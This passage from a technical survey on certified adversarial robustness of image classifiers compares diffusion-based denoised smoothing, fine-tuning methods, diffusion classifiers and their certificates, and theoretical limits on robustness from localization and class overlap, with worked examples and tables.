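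The classifier must already be trained to handle noise, for example with SmoothAdv. Placing such a classifier directly behind the denoiser works badly, because it was trained on noisy images and the denoiser outputs clean ones. On CIFAR-10, this combination reached 55.0% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, compared with 63.2% for SmoothAdv without a denoiser. Adding the local noise raised the combination's accuracy to 65.6%. All three figures come from classifiers trained with extra data.

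The local noise can be weaker than the noise used for certification. For classifiers trained with SmoothAdv, local noise of about half σ worked best. The certified radius still depends on σ alone, because the local noise is part of the base classifier.

| Method | Diffusion model runs per noisy copy | Classifier runs per noisy copy | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
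| One-step denoising | 1 | 1 | 63.0% | 32.1% |
| DensePure | 400 | 40 | 64.6% | 37.4% |
| DiffSmooth | 1 | several | 65.6% | 43.6% |

The classifiers behind these figures differ. DiffSmooth used a much smaller network than the other two, but one trained specifically for robustness.

On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues report improving the best certified accuracy from 42.2% to 48.2% at radius 1.0 and from 36.0% to 53.0% at radius 1.5. The two new figures cannot come from the same classifier, because a classifier's certified accuracy never rises as the radius grows. The larger one probably comes from their BEiT classifier. If so, some of the gain is due to a stronger network.

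Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on how far a denoised picture can lie from the original, but it is too loose to explain the results. The limit is at least σ√d, the typical length of the noise vector, so it would allow a denoised picture to be as far from the original as the noisy one was.

### Pictures unlike those the classifier learned from

A classifier trained on clean photographs may misread a denoised picture even when a person would recognise it. Statisticians call such a change in a model's inputs covariate shift. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, traced it to errors in the predicted noise. Substituting the definition of x_t into the formula for the clean estimate gives

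x̂ = x + σ(ε − ε̂).

The denoised picture is the original plus the prediction error times the noise level σ. In the earlier pixel example, the error was 0.1 and σ was 1.0 on the model's scale, so the pixel ended up 0.1 too high. With twice the noise, the same prediction error would have made it 0.2 too high.

Hedayatnia and colleagues added noise to 3,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, denoised them, and measured how far the results were from the originals. The difference grew as σ increased, both in ℓ2 distance and on a measure of visual similarity. This shows that denoising alters individual pictures, but not that the alterations confuse a classifier.

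Fine-tuning provides better evidence. Carlini and colleagues had already trained a classifier further on denoised pictures with their correct labels, minimising

E[−log h_y(x̂(ε))], with ε drawn at random,

where h_y is the probability that the classifier gives the correct label y. For the network trained only on CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 55.7% to 63.8%. The denoiser stayed the same, so the denoised pictures must have contained useful information that the original classifier could not use.

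Random noise seldom produces the hardest cases, so Hedayatnia and colleagues searched for them. Their loss is

E[max over ε of −log h_y(x̂(ε))].

Finding the true maximum is impractical, so the method draws random noise, computes how changing each noise value would affect the loss after denoising, and moves every value a small step in the direction that increases the loss. It then denoises the picture again and trains the classifier on the result. One step was enough on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The denoiser receives only the sum of picture and noise, so altering the noise has the same effect as altering the picture. The method therefore closely resembles SmoothAdv with one noise vector per picture and a denoiser in front of the classifier.

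The table shows the certified accuracy that Hedayatnia and colleagues measured for three versions of the same classifier on each dataset.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 1.0 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 45.2% | 23.0% | 62% | 40% |
| Fine-tuning with random noise | 57.0% | 42.8% | 68% | 49% |
| Fine-tuning with the hardest noise | 62.8% | 46.6% | 74% | 56% |

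Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 and at least half of it on ImageNet. The ImageNet test used 100 images, so the further gain from 68% to 74% amounts to six images and could be partly due to chance. The CIFAR-10 test used 500 images, which makes its gain of 5.8 points at radius 0.5 more convincing.

### Features that were never in the picture

Sometimes the denoised picture looks natural but shows something from the wrong class. When noise hides most of a picture, the diffusion model has to fill in what is missing, and it may fill in features of another class. Carlini and colleagues suspected that this was why their method did badly at large radii, which require a lot of noise.

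Features invented by the denoiser also cause problems during fine-tuning. If the denoiser turns a noisy picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, ordinary fine-tuning trains the classifier to call that dog a cat. In *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) proposed FT-CADIS, which leaves such pictures out. It makes M denoised copies of each training picture and treats a copy as faithful if the classifier labels it correctly.

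This test cannot distinguish an invented dog from a cat that the classifier mislabels. FT-CADIS therefore repeats the selection throughout training, as the classifier adapts to denoised pictures. When Jang and colleagues fixed the selection at the start, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0 fell from 32.4% to 27.3%. This suggests that many of the copies rejected at first still showed the right object.

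The loss has two parts:

- The selective loss is (1/M) · Σ −log h_y(x̂), summed over the faithful copies only. If there are none, it uses the copy with the highest score for the correct label.
- The adversarial loss applies only if all M copies are faithful. It searches near each denoised copy for the change that moves the classifier's prediction furthest, in KL divergence, from the average prediction over all M copies. It then penalises the largest divergence found.

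The total loss is the selective loss plus λ times the adversarial loss, where λ sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. Suppose M = 4 and the picture shows a cat. If the classifier labels three copies "cat" and one "dog", the three copies labeled "cat" count toward the selective loss and the adversarial loss is zero. If it labels all four "cat", both losses apply.

Jang and colleagues tested each part on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with σ = 1.0:

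| Fine-tuning loss | Clean accuracy | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss on all copies | 54.4% | 28.1% | 17.3% |
| FT-CADIS | 48.1% | 32.5% | 23.7% |
| FT-CADIS, with all copies in the first part | 52.4% | 31.2% | 21.9% |
| FT-CADIS, with all pictures in the second part | 11.2% | 10.2% | 10.2% |

The last row is the strongest evidence that selection matters. When the adversarial loss included pictures with unfaithful copies, training collapsed and the classifier did little better than chance. Selection helped much less in the first part of the loss, where it added 1.3 points at radius 1.0 but lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points. Most of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning therefore came from adversarial training, which needed selection to work.

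On ImageNet, FT-CADIS reached 39.4% certified accuracy at radius 2.0, compared with 29.5% for Carlini and colleagues. The new loss may not explain the whole gap, because the two teams used different classifiers and Carlini and colleagues did no fine-tuning on ImageNet. But FT-CADIS used a classifier less than a third the size and updated only 0.9 million parameters, about 1% of the classifier.

Fine-tuning cannot recover information that the noise has destroyed. The denoised picture contains no information about the original beyond what was in the noisy one, so even a perfect denoiser and classifier could do no better than the best possible classifier of noisy pictures.

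### The best results so far

The table compares each method's certified accuracy on ImageNet with the figure for one-step denoising, without fine-tuning, in the same paper.

| Method | One-step denoising at 0.5 | New method at 0.5 | One-step denoising at 2.0 | New method at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DensePure (2022) | 74.0% | 77.8% | 31.0% | 42.2% |
| FT-CADIS (2024) | 71.1% | 71.9% | 29.5% | 39.4% |
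| Fine-tuning with the hardest noise (2025) | 62% | 74% | 30% | 40% |

Certified accuracy for one-step denoising at radius 0.5 ranges from 62% to 74% across papers, a spread as large as the biggest improvement in the table. Much of the spread comes from differences in classifier, noise levels and test images. Hedayatnia and colleagues, for example, used a smaller classifier and no noise level below 0.5 on ImageNet. Even with σ fixed at 0.5, Carlini and colleagues certified 67.8% at this radius, while Sun and colleagues certified 64.4% when they repeated the test for Dual Randomized Smoothing in 2025. A difference of a few percentage points between papers is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

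DensePure still has the highest figures in the table, but it takes too much computation for most uses. Fine-tuning with the hardest noise runs the diffusion model only once per noisy copy, yet it comes close to DensePure at radius 2.0 and beats it at 3.0, by 29% to 25.8%. That lead would need to be confirmed on more than 100 pictures.

Results at this level may not require a diffusion model. At radius 1.0, the adapter method from the previous section certified 65.1% without a denoiser, compared with 67.0% for DensePure and 64% for fine-tuning with the hardest noise.

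## Classifying by a diffusion model's likelihoods

Denoised smoothing uses two networks, a diffusion model that denoises the picture and a classifier that labels it. A diffusion model can also do the labelling if it takes a class label as an extra input, so that it can denoise the same picture given the label "cat", "dog" or "ship".

Most classifiers are discriminative, meaning that they learn the probability of each label given the picture, p(y|x), directly. A generative classifier instead learns how probable a picture is within each class, p(x|y), and applies Bayes' theorem:

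p(y|x) = p(x|y)p(y) / Σ p(x|y′)p(y′), summed over all classes y′.

Here p(x|y) is the likelihood, and p(y) is the prior, the share of class y among all pictures.

Suppose a picture has a likelihood of 0.03 under "cat" and 0.01 under "dog". If the two classes are equally common, the probability of "cat" is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.01), or 75%. If dogs are four times as common as cats, the priors are 0.8 for "dog" and 0.2 for "cat". Multiplying each likelihood by its prior gives 0.008 for "dog" and 0.006 for "cat", so the probability of "cat" falls to 43%. CIFAR-10 has the same number of pictures in each class, so the priors cancel and the classifier picks the class with the highest likelihood.

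### A lower bound in place of the likelihood

A diffusion model generates a picture through a chain of less and less noisy versions, and countless chains could end at the same picture. The likelihood is an integral over all of them, which is impractical to compute. But it is easy to produce chains in the other direction, by adding noise to the picture. If q is the distribution of those chains and p is the model's distribution, then

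log p(x|y) = log E[p(x, chain|y)/q(chain|x)] ≥ E[log(p(x, chain|y)/q(chain|x))],

where E is the average over chains from q. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. For a diffusion model it reduces to a sum of denoising errors:

−Σ w_t E‖h(x + σ_t ε, σ_t, y) − x‖² + C.

Here h is the model's estimate of the clean image from a noisy copy, the noise level σ_t and a class y. The w_t are fixed weights, and C is a constant.

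Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, used these errors as class scores to resist attacks. Their diffusion classifier adds noise to the picture, denoises it once for each class, and measures how far each result is from the original. It repeats this at many noise levels and returns the class with the smallest weighted error. The right label should give the smallest error because it helps the model fill in what the noise hides.

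The classifier's accuracy depends heavily on how the noise levels are weighted. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) compared several weightings on 512 CIFAR-10 pictures. Accuracy was 94.9% with the weights used to train the diffusion model, 85.8% with equal weights, and only 44.5% with the ELBO weights. The ELBO weights shrink roughly as 1/σ_t³, so the faintest noise dominates the sum. At those levels the picture is still clear and the label can hardly affect the result, which probably explains the low accuracy. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) instead uses only the noisiest fifth of the timesteps when classifying attributes. The best-performing classifier is therefore only loosely an application of Bayes' theorem, since its scores no longer bound the likelihood.

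Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues showed in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) that exact likelihoods can also be computed, by replacing the random chain with a deterministic path. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (2021) used such models to classify CIFAR-10 images and found them vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. When Chen and colleagues attacked this classifier in 2023, its accuracy fell from 95.0% to zero. Their own diffusion classifier kept 77.0% accuracy against perturbations of ℓ2 norm 0.5 and 35.9% against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. This suggests that the robustness comes mainly from averaging errors over noise, and that an accurate likelihood is not enough.

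Chen and colleagues instead attributed the remaining weakness to poor density estimates or to the gap between the bound and the likelihood. They calculated the output of an ideal diffusion model, and the classifier built from it withstood every attack. But this model minimises error on the test pictures as well as the training pictures, so it has in effect memorised both. An altered picture of a cat is still much closer to the memorised original than to any picture of a dog, so a perfect result was almost inevitable.

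### A certificate from one worst-case slope

All these figures come from attacks, so the 2024 paper looked for a proof. The class scores are averages over Gaussian noise, so they change gradually as the picture moves, for the same reason that a smoothed classifier's vote shares do. If the model's outputs are clipped to the range from 0 to 1, the paper's theorem limits the change in any class probability to L per unit of ℓ2 distance, where

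L = (1/(2√2)) · (√(2/π) + 2/√d) · (1/T) Σ w_t/σ_t.

Here d is the number of values in the picture and T is the number of noise levels. The top class's probability can fall by up to L per unit of distance while the runner-up's rises by up to L, so the certified radius is (pA − pB)/(2L).

This radius cannot exceed about 0.39, even if pA is 1 and pB is 0. In practice it averaged only 0.0002. Chen and colleagues raised the average to 0.156 by ignoring all noise levels up to 0.5. They warn that the classifier then relies only on very noisy images, which could make it easier to attack even though the certificate is larger.

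The certificate is loose because it assumes that both scores change at the fastest possible rate all the way from the original picture to the altered one. A ceiling of 0.39 corresponds to an L of about 1.3, but the researchers' search for the steepest slope around CIFAR-10 test pictures found none above 0.02. The search doesn't rule out steeper slopes, so its result can't replace L in the formula. Some of the looseness is avoidable, since the bound uses √(2/π), about 0.80, where the paper's appendix proves 0.40 for the same kind of average. But using the smaller constant could at most double the radius.

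### Scoring pictures that are already noisy

Randomized smoothing gives larger radii because it uses the vote share at the particular picture. But its base classifier has to label noisy copies, and the diffusion classifier is designed for clean pictures. Chen and colleagues therefore derived lower bounds on the likelihood of the noisy copy itself. The resulting classifiers, called noised diffusion classifiers, come in two versions.

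The Exact Posterior Noised Diffusion Classifier (EPNDC) adds more noise to the noisy copy, then estimates the picture at a slightly lower noise level in two ways. One estimate is a weighted average of the noisy copy and the noisier picture. The diffusion model makes the other from only the noisier picture and a class label. The error for that class is the squared difference between the two estimates, weighted and summed over noise levels.

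Suppose a pixel has the value 0.4 in the noisy copy, where the noise level is 0.25, and 1.0 after added noise raises the level to 0.6. The weighted average of these two values for level 0.5 is 0.78. If the model's clean estimate of the pixel is 0.3 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", its estimates for level 0.5 are 0.79 for "cat" and 0.73 for "dog", so "cat" has the smaller error.

The Approximated Posterior Noised Diffusion Classifier (APNDC) is simpler. It denoises the noisy copy once without a class label, adds more noise to the noisy copy, and denoises the result once for each class. It then picks the class whose reconstructions are closest to the one made without a label. Chen and colleagues show that this approximates averaging the EPNDC bound over many noisy versions of the denoised picture and needs only one extra run of the network.

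Either classifier can serve as the base classifier in CERTIFY, with one vote for each noisy copy.

### Results and cost

The CIFAR-10 test used 512 images, 10,000 noisy copies of each, one off-the-shelf diffusion model with 55 million parameters, and no extra training data. At radius 0.5, APNDC certified 70.7% of images, compared with 64.6% for DensePure. The table gives the certified accuracy at other radii.

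| Method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DensePure | 76.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| Denoising, then the diffusion classifier | 68.8% | 41.2% | 25.6% |
| EPNDC, 100 noise levels | 77.4% | 35.7% | 24.4% |
| APNDC, 100 noise levels | 80.7% | 50.8% | 35.2% |
| APNDC, 1,000 noise levels | 82.2% | 54.5% | 38.2% |

Chen and colleagues also used the same diffusion model for one-step denoising, followed by an ordinary classifier. This reached 59.8% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, about 11 points less than APNDC, so a better diffusion model does not explain the gain.

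The figures up to radius 0.75 come from σ = 0.25, where 10,000 copies can certify a radius of at most 0.80. Certifying 0.75 requires more than 99.8% of the votes, and over half of the pictures got that many. At radius 1.0, however, DiffSmooth (43.6%) and fine-tuning with the hardest noise (46.6%) did better than APNDC. The test set had only 512 pictures, so a score of 70.7% supports a population share of at least 65%, with 95% confidence, by the formula in the first section.

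On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues shrank the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels because they had no class-conditional diffusion model for larger ones. Using only 1,000 noisy copies of each picture, APNDC certified 38.3% of 512 pictures at radius 0.5 and 32.8% at radius 1.0. When they reran DensePure at the same size, it certified 29.3% and 18.6%. These results are not comparable with those for full-size pictures, because a perturbation of norm 1.0 changes each value of a small picture more than three times as much.

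The number of network runs needed to classify a picture is the number of noisy copies times the number of noise levels times the number of classes. For CIFAR-10, that is 10 million runs per picture with 100 noise levels and 100 million with 1,000. The paper gives figures ten times as high, which do not match its formula. Using the same noise for every class makes the comparison between classes less variable, so fewer noise levels are enough. Reducing the noise levels from 1,000 to 100 lowered certified accuracy by 1.5 to 3.7 percentage points at the radii in the table.

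ImageNet's 1,000 classes are a bigger obstacle. Certifying one small picture would take about 3 million seconds, or 35 days, on a single graphics card. The sift-and-refine method first scores every class at a few noise levels, discards those that score far worse than the best one, and scores only the rest in full. This reduces the time to about 28 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that needing this much computation makes the benefits primarily theoretical.

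### When the bound ranks the classes wrongly

The true log-likelihood of each class equals its lower bound plus a nonnegative gap. If the gap is the same for every class, the bounds rank the classes correctly, however large the gap is. The bounds rank two classes in the wrong order when the more likely class has the larger gap and the gaps differ by more than the log-likelihoods do.

In the cat and dog example, the log-likelihoods are −3.5 and −4.6. If the gap is 2.0 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog", the bounds are −5.5 and −5.1. "Dog" now has the higher bound, and the calculated probability of "cat" falls from 75% to 40%. This could happen if the model's chains fit pictures of dogs better than pictures of cats.

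With a noised diffusion classifier, each such mistake on a noisy copy adds one vote for the wrong label. These votes shrink the radius or, if they are the majority, make the smoothed classifier return "dog", so certified accuracy falls. The certificate remains sound because the smoothing theorem allows any base classifier. The cruder certificate also remains sound, since L limits how fast the computed scores can change, whether or not they match the likelihoods. However, it requires confidence bounds on those scores, because the classifier estimates them from a finite number of noise samples.

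The smoothing certificate covers only the majority vote over noisy copies. Chen and colleagues believe the original diffusion classifier, which also uses nearly clean images, is more robust, and they recommend it for practical use. The evidence for its robustness is weaker, because its 77.0% accuracy at radius 0.5 was measured under attack, while APNDC's 70.7% is certified.

### Work since 2024

Most later research has tried to reduce the computation diffusion models require or to use them differently, rather than to tighten the certificate for these classifiers. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports that diffusion-based smoothing can take as long as 52 minutes, and proposes a single model in place of a separate denoiser and classifier. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses diffusion models only to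 train an ordinary classifier, so they add no computation when the classifier is used. Its robustness results are empirical.

Other papers keep the generative classifier but do not certify it. A diffusion classifier's accuracy varies with the noise it draws, so *Noise Matters* (2025) optimises the noise, but the method still needs a separate run for each class. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) replaces the diffusion model with an autoregressive one, which generates a picture piece by piece. Emmanouilidis and colleagues do seek certificates, but they fit a Gaussian mixture to an encoder's latent space, where the likelihood of each class has an exact formula, so they don't need a lower bound.

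## When the data allow a robust classifier to exist

Better training and tighter proofs can raise certified accuracy only if the data allow some classifier to be robust. Several papers from 2018 argued that no classifier can be robust on high-dimensional data, but their theorems assume that the data are spread out in a way that real images may not be.

### The impossibility arguments

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, treat a picture as a point in a cube with sides of length 1 and one dimension for each of its d values. They make three assumptions:

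- The classifier gives a label to every point in the cube.
- The region that it labels as class c fills at most half of the cube.
- The probability density of class c never exceeds a limit U. A class spread evenly over the cube has U = 1, and a class confined to a small part of it has a much larger U.

A random picture of class c is then either misclassified already or within ℓ2 distance ε of a point with another label, with probability at least

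1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The published theorem has 2πε² in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that this is a misprint and that the proof gives πε².

The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, which gives the least amount a set can grow when every point within distance ε of it is added. The points that the classifier does not label as class c fill at least half of the cube. More than 99.3% of the cube lies within distance 1 of any set that large. The safe points therefore fill less than 0.7% of the cube, so at most 0.7% × U of the pictures in class c can be safe.

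The assumption that the classifier labels every point makes little difference in practice. A classifier could answer "don't know" over most of the cube, but an attacker could then push pictures into that region. The assumption about half the cube can fail for at most one class. The argument also depends on U being small, and even a tiny departure from an even spread can make U too large. Suppose the pictures of class c fill a cube with sides of 0.998. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, this cube has only 0.2% of the original volume, so U is about 470 and the bound for ε = 1 falls below zero. The theorem then can't rule out a robust classifier, though this doesn't prove that one exists.

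Shafahi and colleagues also showed that high dimension alone does not make data vulnerable. They considered enlarging MNIST's 28 by 28 images of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Doubling the images' width this way exactly doubles the ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier, because U grows fast enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions.

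Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, assumed instead that each class satisfies Talagrand's transport inequality. If μ is the distribution of the class and ν is any other distribution, then

W₂(ν, μ) ≤ σ√(2 KL(ν‖μ)).

W₂ measures the average distance that probability must move to turn ν into μ, and σ describes how widely the class is spread. If ν is the part of the class that a classifier gets wrong, and that part has probability err, then its KL divergence from the whole class is ln(1/err), so its average distance from the rest is at most σ√(2 ln(1/err)). Dohmatob proved that beyond this distance, robust accuracy on the class falls at least as fast as a Gaussian curve. With an error rate of 1%, this distance is 3.0σ, and at 5σ robust accuracy is at most 15%.

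This theorem requires the classifier to make some errors, whereas the one by Shafahi and colleagues also covers perfect classifiers. The main weakness of this theorem is that σ can be very large, because it must be at least the standard deviation of the class in its widest direction. Suppose the average brightness of pictures in a CIFAR-10 class varies with a standard deviation of 0.1. In ℓ2 distance that is 0.1 × √3072, or 5.5, so the critical distance for a 1% error rate is at least 17. The theorem then does not apply to perturbations of length 1.

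Dohmatob tested the theorem's prediction on MNIST with one network trained without any defence. As predicted, its accuracy fell slowly and then collapsed as the attack grew stronger. But an undefended network might behave like this on any data, so the test is weak evidence about the best possible classifier.

Both arguments apply only when any sizeable set, either in the whole cube or within a class, is a small distance from most of the other points. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) continues this line of work for networks with random weights.

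### Localized and strongly localized data

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) starts from the fact that people recognise slightly altered pictures very well. If people are robust classifiers, natural pictures must violate the assumptions of the impossibility theorems.

They call a distribution q (C, ε, δ)-concentrated if some set S satisfies

q(S) ≥ 1 − δ and Vol(S) ≤ C · exp(−dε).

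This means that a set of exponentially small volume contains all but a share δ of the probability. In *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) renamed such distributions "localized" because "concentration of measure" already refers to the rapid growth of sets, which the impossibility theorems use.

Localization is necessary for robustness. Suppose the data lie well inside a ball of radius 1, and some classifier has a robust risk of at most δ against perturbations of length ε. Then at least one class is (C, ε, δ)-localized, where C is the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class. The set S consists of the points in that region at least ε from its edge. Removing the outer layer of thickness ε leaves at most (1 − ε)^d of the region's volume, which is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ for d = 3,072 and ε = 0.01.

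If K classes are equally common, all of them must be localized, with Kδ in place of δ. With ten classes and a robust risk of 5%, only half of each class needs to lie in such a set. The volume requirement is also easy to meet, because a high-dimensional shape loses nearly all its volume when it shrinks slightly. Even a class spread evenly over a cube with sides of 0.99 is localized, and the cube's volume falls as d grows.

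Localization is not sufficient, because two classes could both occupy the same tiny set. No classifier could then tell them apart, even without an attacker. Pal and colleagues therefore define a distribution as (ε, δ, γ)-strongly localized if each class k has a set S_k such that

q_k(S_k) ≥ 1 − δ and q_k(all points within 2ε of any other class's set) ≤ γ.

Under this condition, some classifier has robust risk at most δ + γ. It assigns label k to every point within ε of S_k, except points that are also within ε of another class's set. The distance in the definition is 2ε because the attacker can move an image by up to ε and the other class's region extends ε beyond its set.

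In the proof of this result, the classifier is robust because the classes are far apart. The proof never uses the volume of the sets, and small volume matters only because it leaves room for this separation.

Pal and colleagues illustrate this with two classes on a high-dimensional sphere. Class 1 lies within a distance of 0.1 of one pole, and its density rises without limit towards the pole. Class 2 covers the rest of the sphere evenly. Because U is infinite for class 1, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues places no limit on its robustness. A classifier that cuts the sphere at distance 0.1 leaves only a fifth of class 1 exposed to perturbations of 0.02, however many dimensions the sphere has. But the general result proves only that a robust classifier exists, not how to find one from training data.

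### Two Gaussian classes

For two equally common Gaussian classes, one can calculate the best possible robust accuracy exactly. Let both have standard deviation σ in every direction, and let their means be a distance D apart. An attacker with radius r can shift every input by r towards the other class's mean. The classifier then faces two Gaussian classes whose means are only D − 2r apart, and no classifier can tell these apart with an accuracy above

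Φ((D/2 − r)/σ).

A flat boundary halfway between the means achieves this accuracy, because it protects every correctly classified input more than r away. The table uses D = 4.

| Attack radius r | Best robust accuracy, σ = 1 | Best robust accuracy, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 99.997% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 99.9% |
| 1.0 | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| 1.5 | 69.1% | 84.1% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 50% |

At r = 2, half the distance between the means, the attacker can make the two classes identical, so no classifier can do better than guessing. When the classes are more tightly clustered, accuracy stays high until r is closer to 2, then drops more suddenly. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula.

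### The ellipsoid conditions

For real data, nobody knows the sets S_k. Emmanouilidis and colleagues made them explicit for Gaussian mixtures, where class i has mean μ_i and covariance matrix Σ_i. Their set is the ellipsoid

S_i = {x : (x − μ_i)ᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ (x − μ_i) ≤ r_i²}.

It contains every point within r_i standard deviations of the mean, where each direction has its own standard deviation. For a Gaussian, no other set with the same probability has a smaller volume. The ellipsoids must meet three conditions:

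- Each ellipsoid must contain enough of its class. The squared distance in the definition follows a χ² distribution, that of a sum of d squared standard Gaussian variables. If F is its cumulative distribution function, the ellipsoid contains a share F(r_i²) of the class, so δ must be at least 1 − F(r_i²).
- The volume of each ellipsoid must be at most C · exp(−ε).
- Few members of class i may fall near another class's ellipsoid. To check this, one enlarges ellipsoid j from r_j to R_j = r_j + 2ε/s_j, where s_j is the smallest standard deviation of class j in any direction. The shares of class i inside the enlarged ellipsoids must add up to at most γ.

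The first condition should be δ ≥ 1 − F(r_i²), but the paper prints it as δ ≤ 1 − F(r_i²). Its proof correctly requires the ellipsoid to contain at least 1 − δ of the class, then reverses the inequality in the next step. In two dimensions, an ellipsoid with r_i² = 9.21 contains 99% of its class, so δ must be at least 0.01. The printed condition would allow δ = 0, which would mean the ellipsoid contains the whole class.

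The volume condition is weak here. Pal and colleagues set C to the volume of a region inside a bounded space, but Gaussian data are unbounded, and any ellipsoid meets the condition if C is large enough.

The separation condition also needs a correction. The paper calculates the share of class i inside ellipsoid j with a non-central χ² distribution, which is valid only if the two classes have the same covariance. Suppose inputs are single numbers, class j has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and class i has mean 8 and standard deviation 3. If R_j = 3, the formula gives an overlap of about 0.00003%, but the true overlap is 4.8%.

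Even with equal covariances, ellipsoids are a poor choice of set in high dimensions. Suppose two classes have σ = 1, the attack radius is 1, and δ = γ = 1%, which guarantees a robust accuracy of 98%. The exact formula requires means 6.1 apart for this accuracy. The ellipsoid conditions require about 7.3 in two dimensions and about 17 in 512 dimensions, because most of a high-dimensional Gaussian's probability mass lies far from its mean, and ellipsoids large enough to contain that mass overlap unless the means are far apart. Failing these conditions therefore doesn't show that a robust classifier is impossible. In tests on synthetic mixtures, the classifier that Emmanouilidis and colleagues build from these ellipsoids certified a larger fraction of inputs than the 1 − δ − γ that the general theorem guarantees.

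### Evidence from real images

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localization on photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and pictures from ten AI image generators. For each class, they computed the volume of a box containing all its pictures and aligned with the directions in which the pictures varied most. For the seeds, the typical side of the box was 0.45 at 32 by 32 pixels and 0.05 at 96 by 96.

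The bound of Shafahi and colleagues is useless for boxes this small. Even at 32 by 32 pixels, it would take effect only if the attacker changed a typical pixel value by about half the range from black to white.

The evidence that classes become more localized at higher resolution is weaker. A 96 by 96 picture has 27,648 values, and the researchers had only about 30,000 pictures of each kind of seed, all made by altering 300 originals. With so few pictures per dimension, the box will look too thin in some directions. They also did not test whether the classes were far enough apart, a test they consider intractable for real images. Their results therefore support the necessary condition but do not show whether the sufficient one holds.

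They then attacked 16 classifiers per dataset at each of four resolutions. The table shows how large a perturbation was needed to fool the most robust classifier on 90% of the pictures it had labelled correctly. The ℓ2 norms are calculated from the published mean squared errors.

| Dataset | Typical change per value, 64 by 64 | Typical change per value, 400 by 400 | ℓ2 norm, 64 by 64 | ℓ2 norm, 400 by 400 |
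|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.6 levels | 1.7 levels | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 levels | 1.9 levels | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated pictures | 2.2 levels | 0.4 levels | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the number of dimensions grows. The change needed per value did shrink, but the ℓ2 norm of the whole change, which most certificates use, increased on all three datasets. It increased much less than the 6.25-fold rise that enlarging pictures by copying pixels would allow.

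These results describe particular trained networks, not the limit for all classifiers. Shafahi and colleagues found that networks trained in the ordinary way were much easier to fool on enlarged MNIST, even though enlarging the images had not changed the best classifier's limit relative to image size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues likewise leave open whether the data or the networks are responsible.

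Pal and colleagues showed that a classifier can exploit localization, at least on MNIST. They assumed that the images of each digit lie near a low-dimensional flat subspace. Their method and randomized smoothing each certified some perturbations that the other could not.

### The ceiling set by overlapping classes

Some pictures could belong to more than one class, such as a badly written 5 that looks like a 6. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier, which uses the true probability of every label for every picture. If the Bayes error is 3%, no classifier can exceed 97% clean accuracy on the population or 97% certified accuracy at any radius. Dohmatob's theorem requires a classifier to make some errors, and overlap between classes guarantees that every classifier does.

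An attacker lowers this ceiling further. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and one can pair 10% of the cats, each with a different dog at most 2r away. The attacker can move both pictures in a pair to their midpoint. The classifier gives a single answer there, so it gets one of the two wrong, and robust accuracy cannot exceed 95%. In the Gaussian example with σ = 1 and r = 1, one can pair 31.7% of each class, which gives the ceiling of 84.1% in the table.

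Finding the largest possible share of such pairs is an optimal transport problem. According to *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020), Bhagoji and colleagues proved in 2019 that, for two classes, the solution is directly related to the best possible robustness.

For real images, the ceiling is unknown because it depends on the true distribution, but certified results give a lower bound on it. For CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, the diffusion classifier results in the previous section put that bound at 65%, with 95% confidence. A pretrained encoder cannot raise the ceiling, because an encoder followed by a classifier is still a classifier of the original images.

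## What a certificate in latent space says about the input

An encoder can make classes easier to separate, but an attacker still alters the picture and not the feature vector. A guarantee about latent space protects the picture only if something connects distances in the two spaces. Three arrangements are easy to confuse:

- **Input noise.** The system adds noise to the picture, and each noisy copy passes through the encoder and then a classifier. The two networks together form the base classifier, so the smoothing theorem certifies the label against every change to the picture with an ℓ2 norm below the certified radius. The proof requires no knowledge of the encoder.
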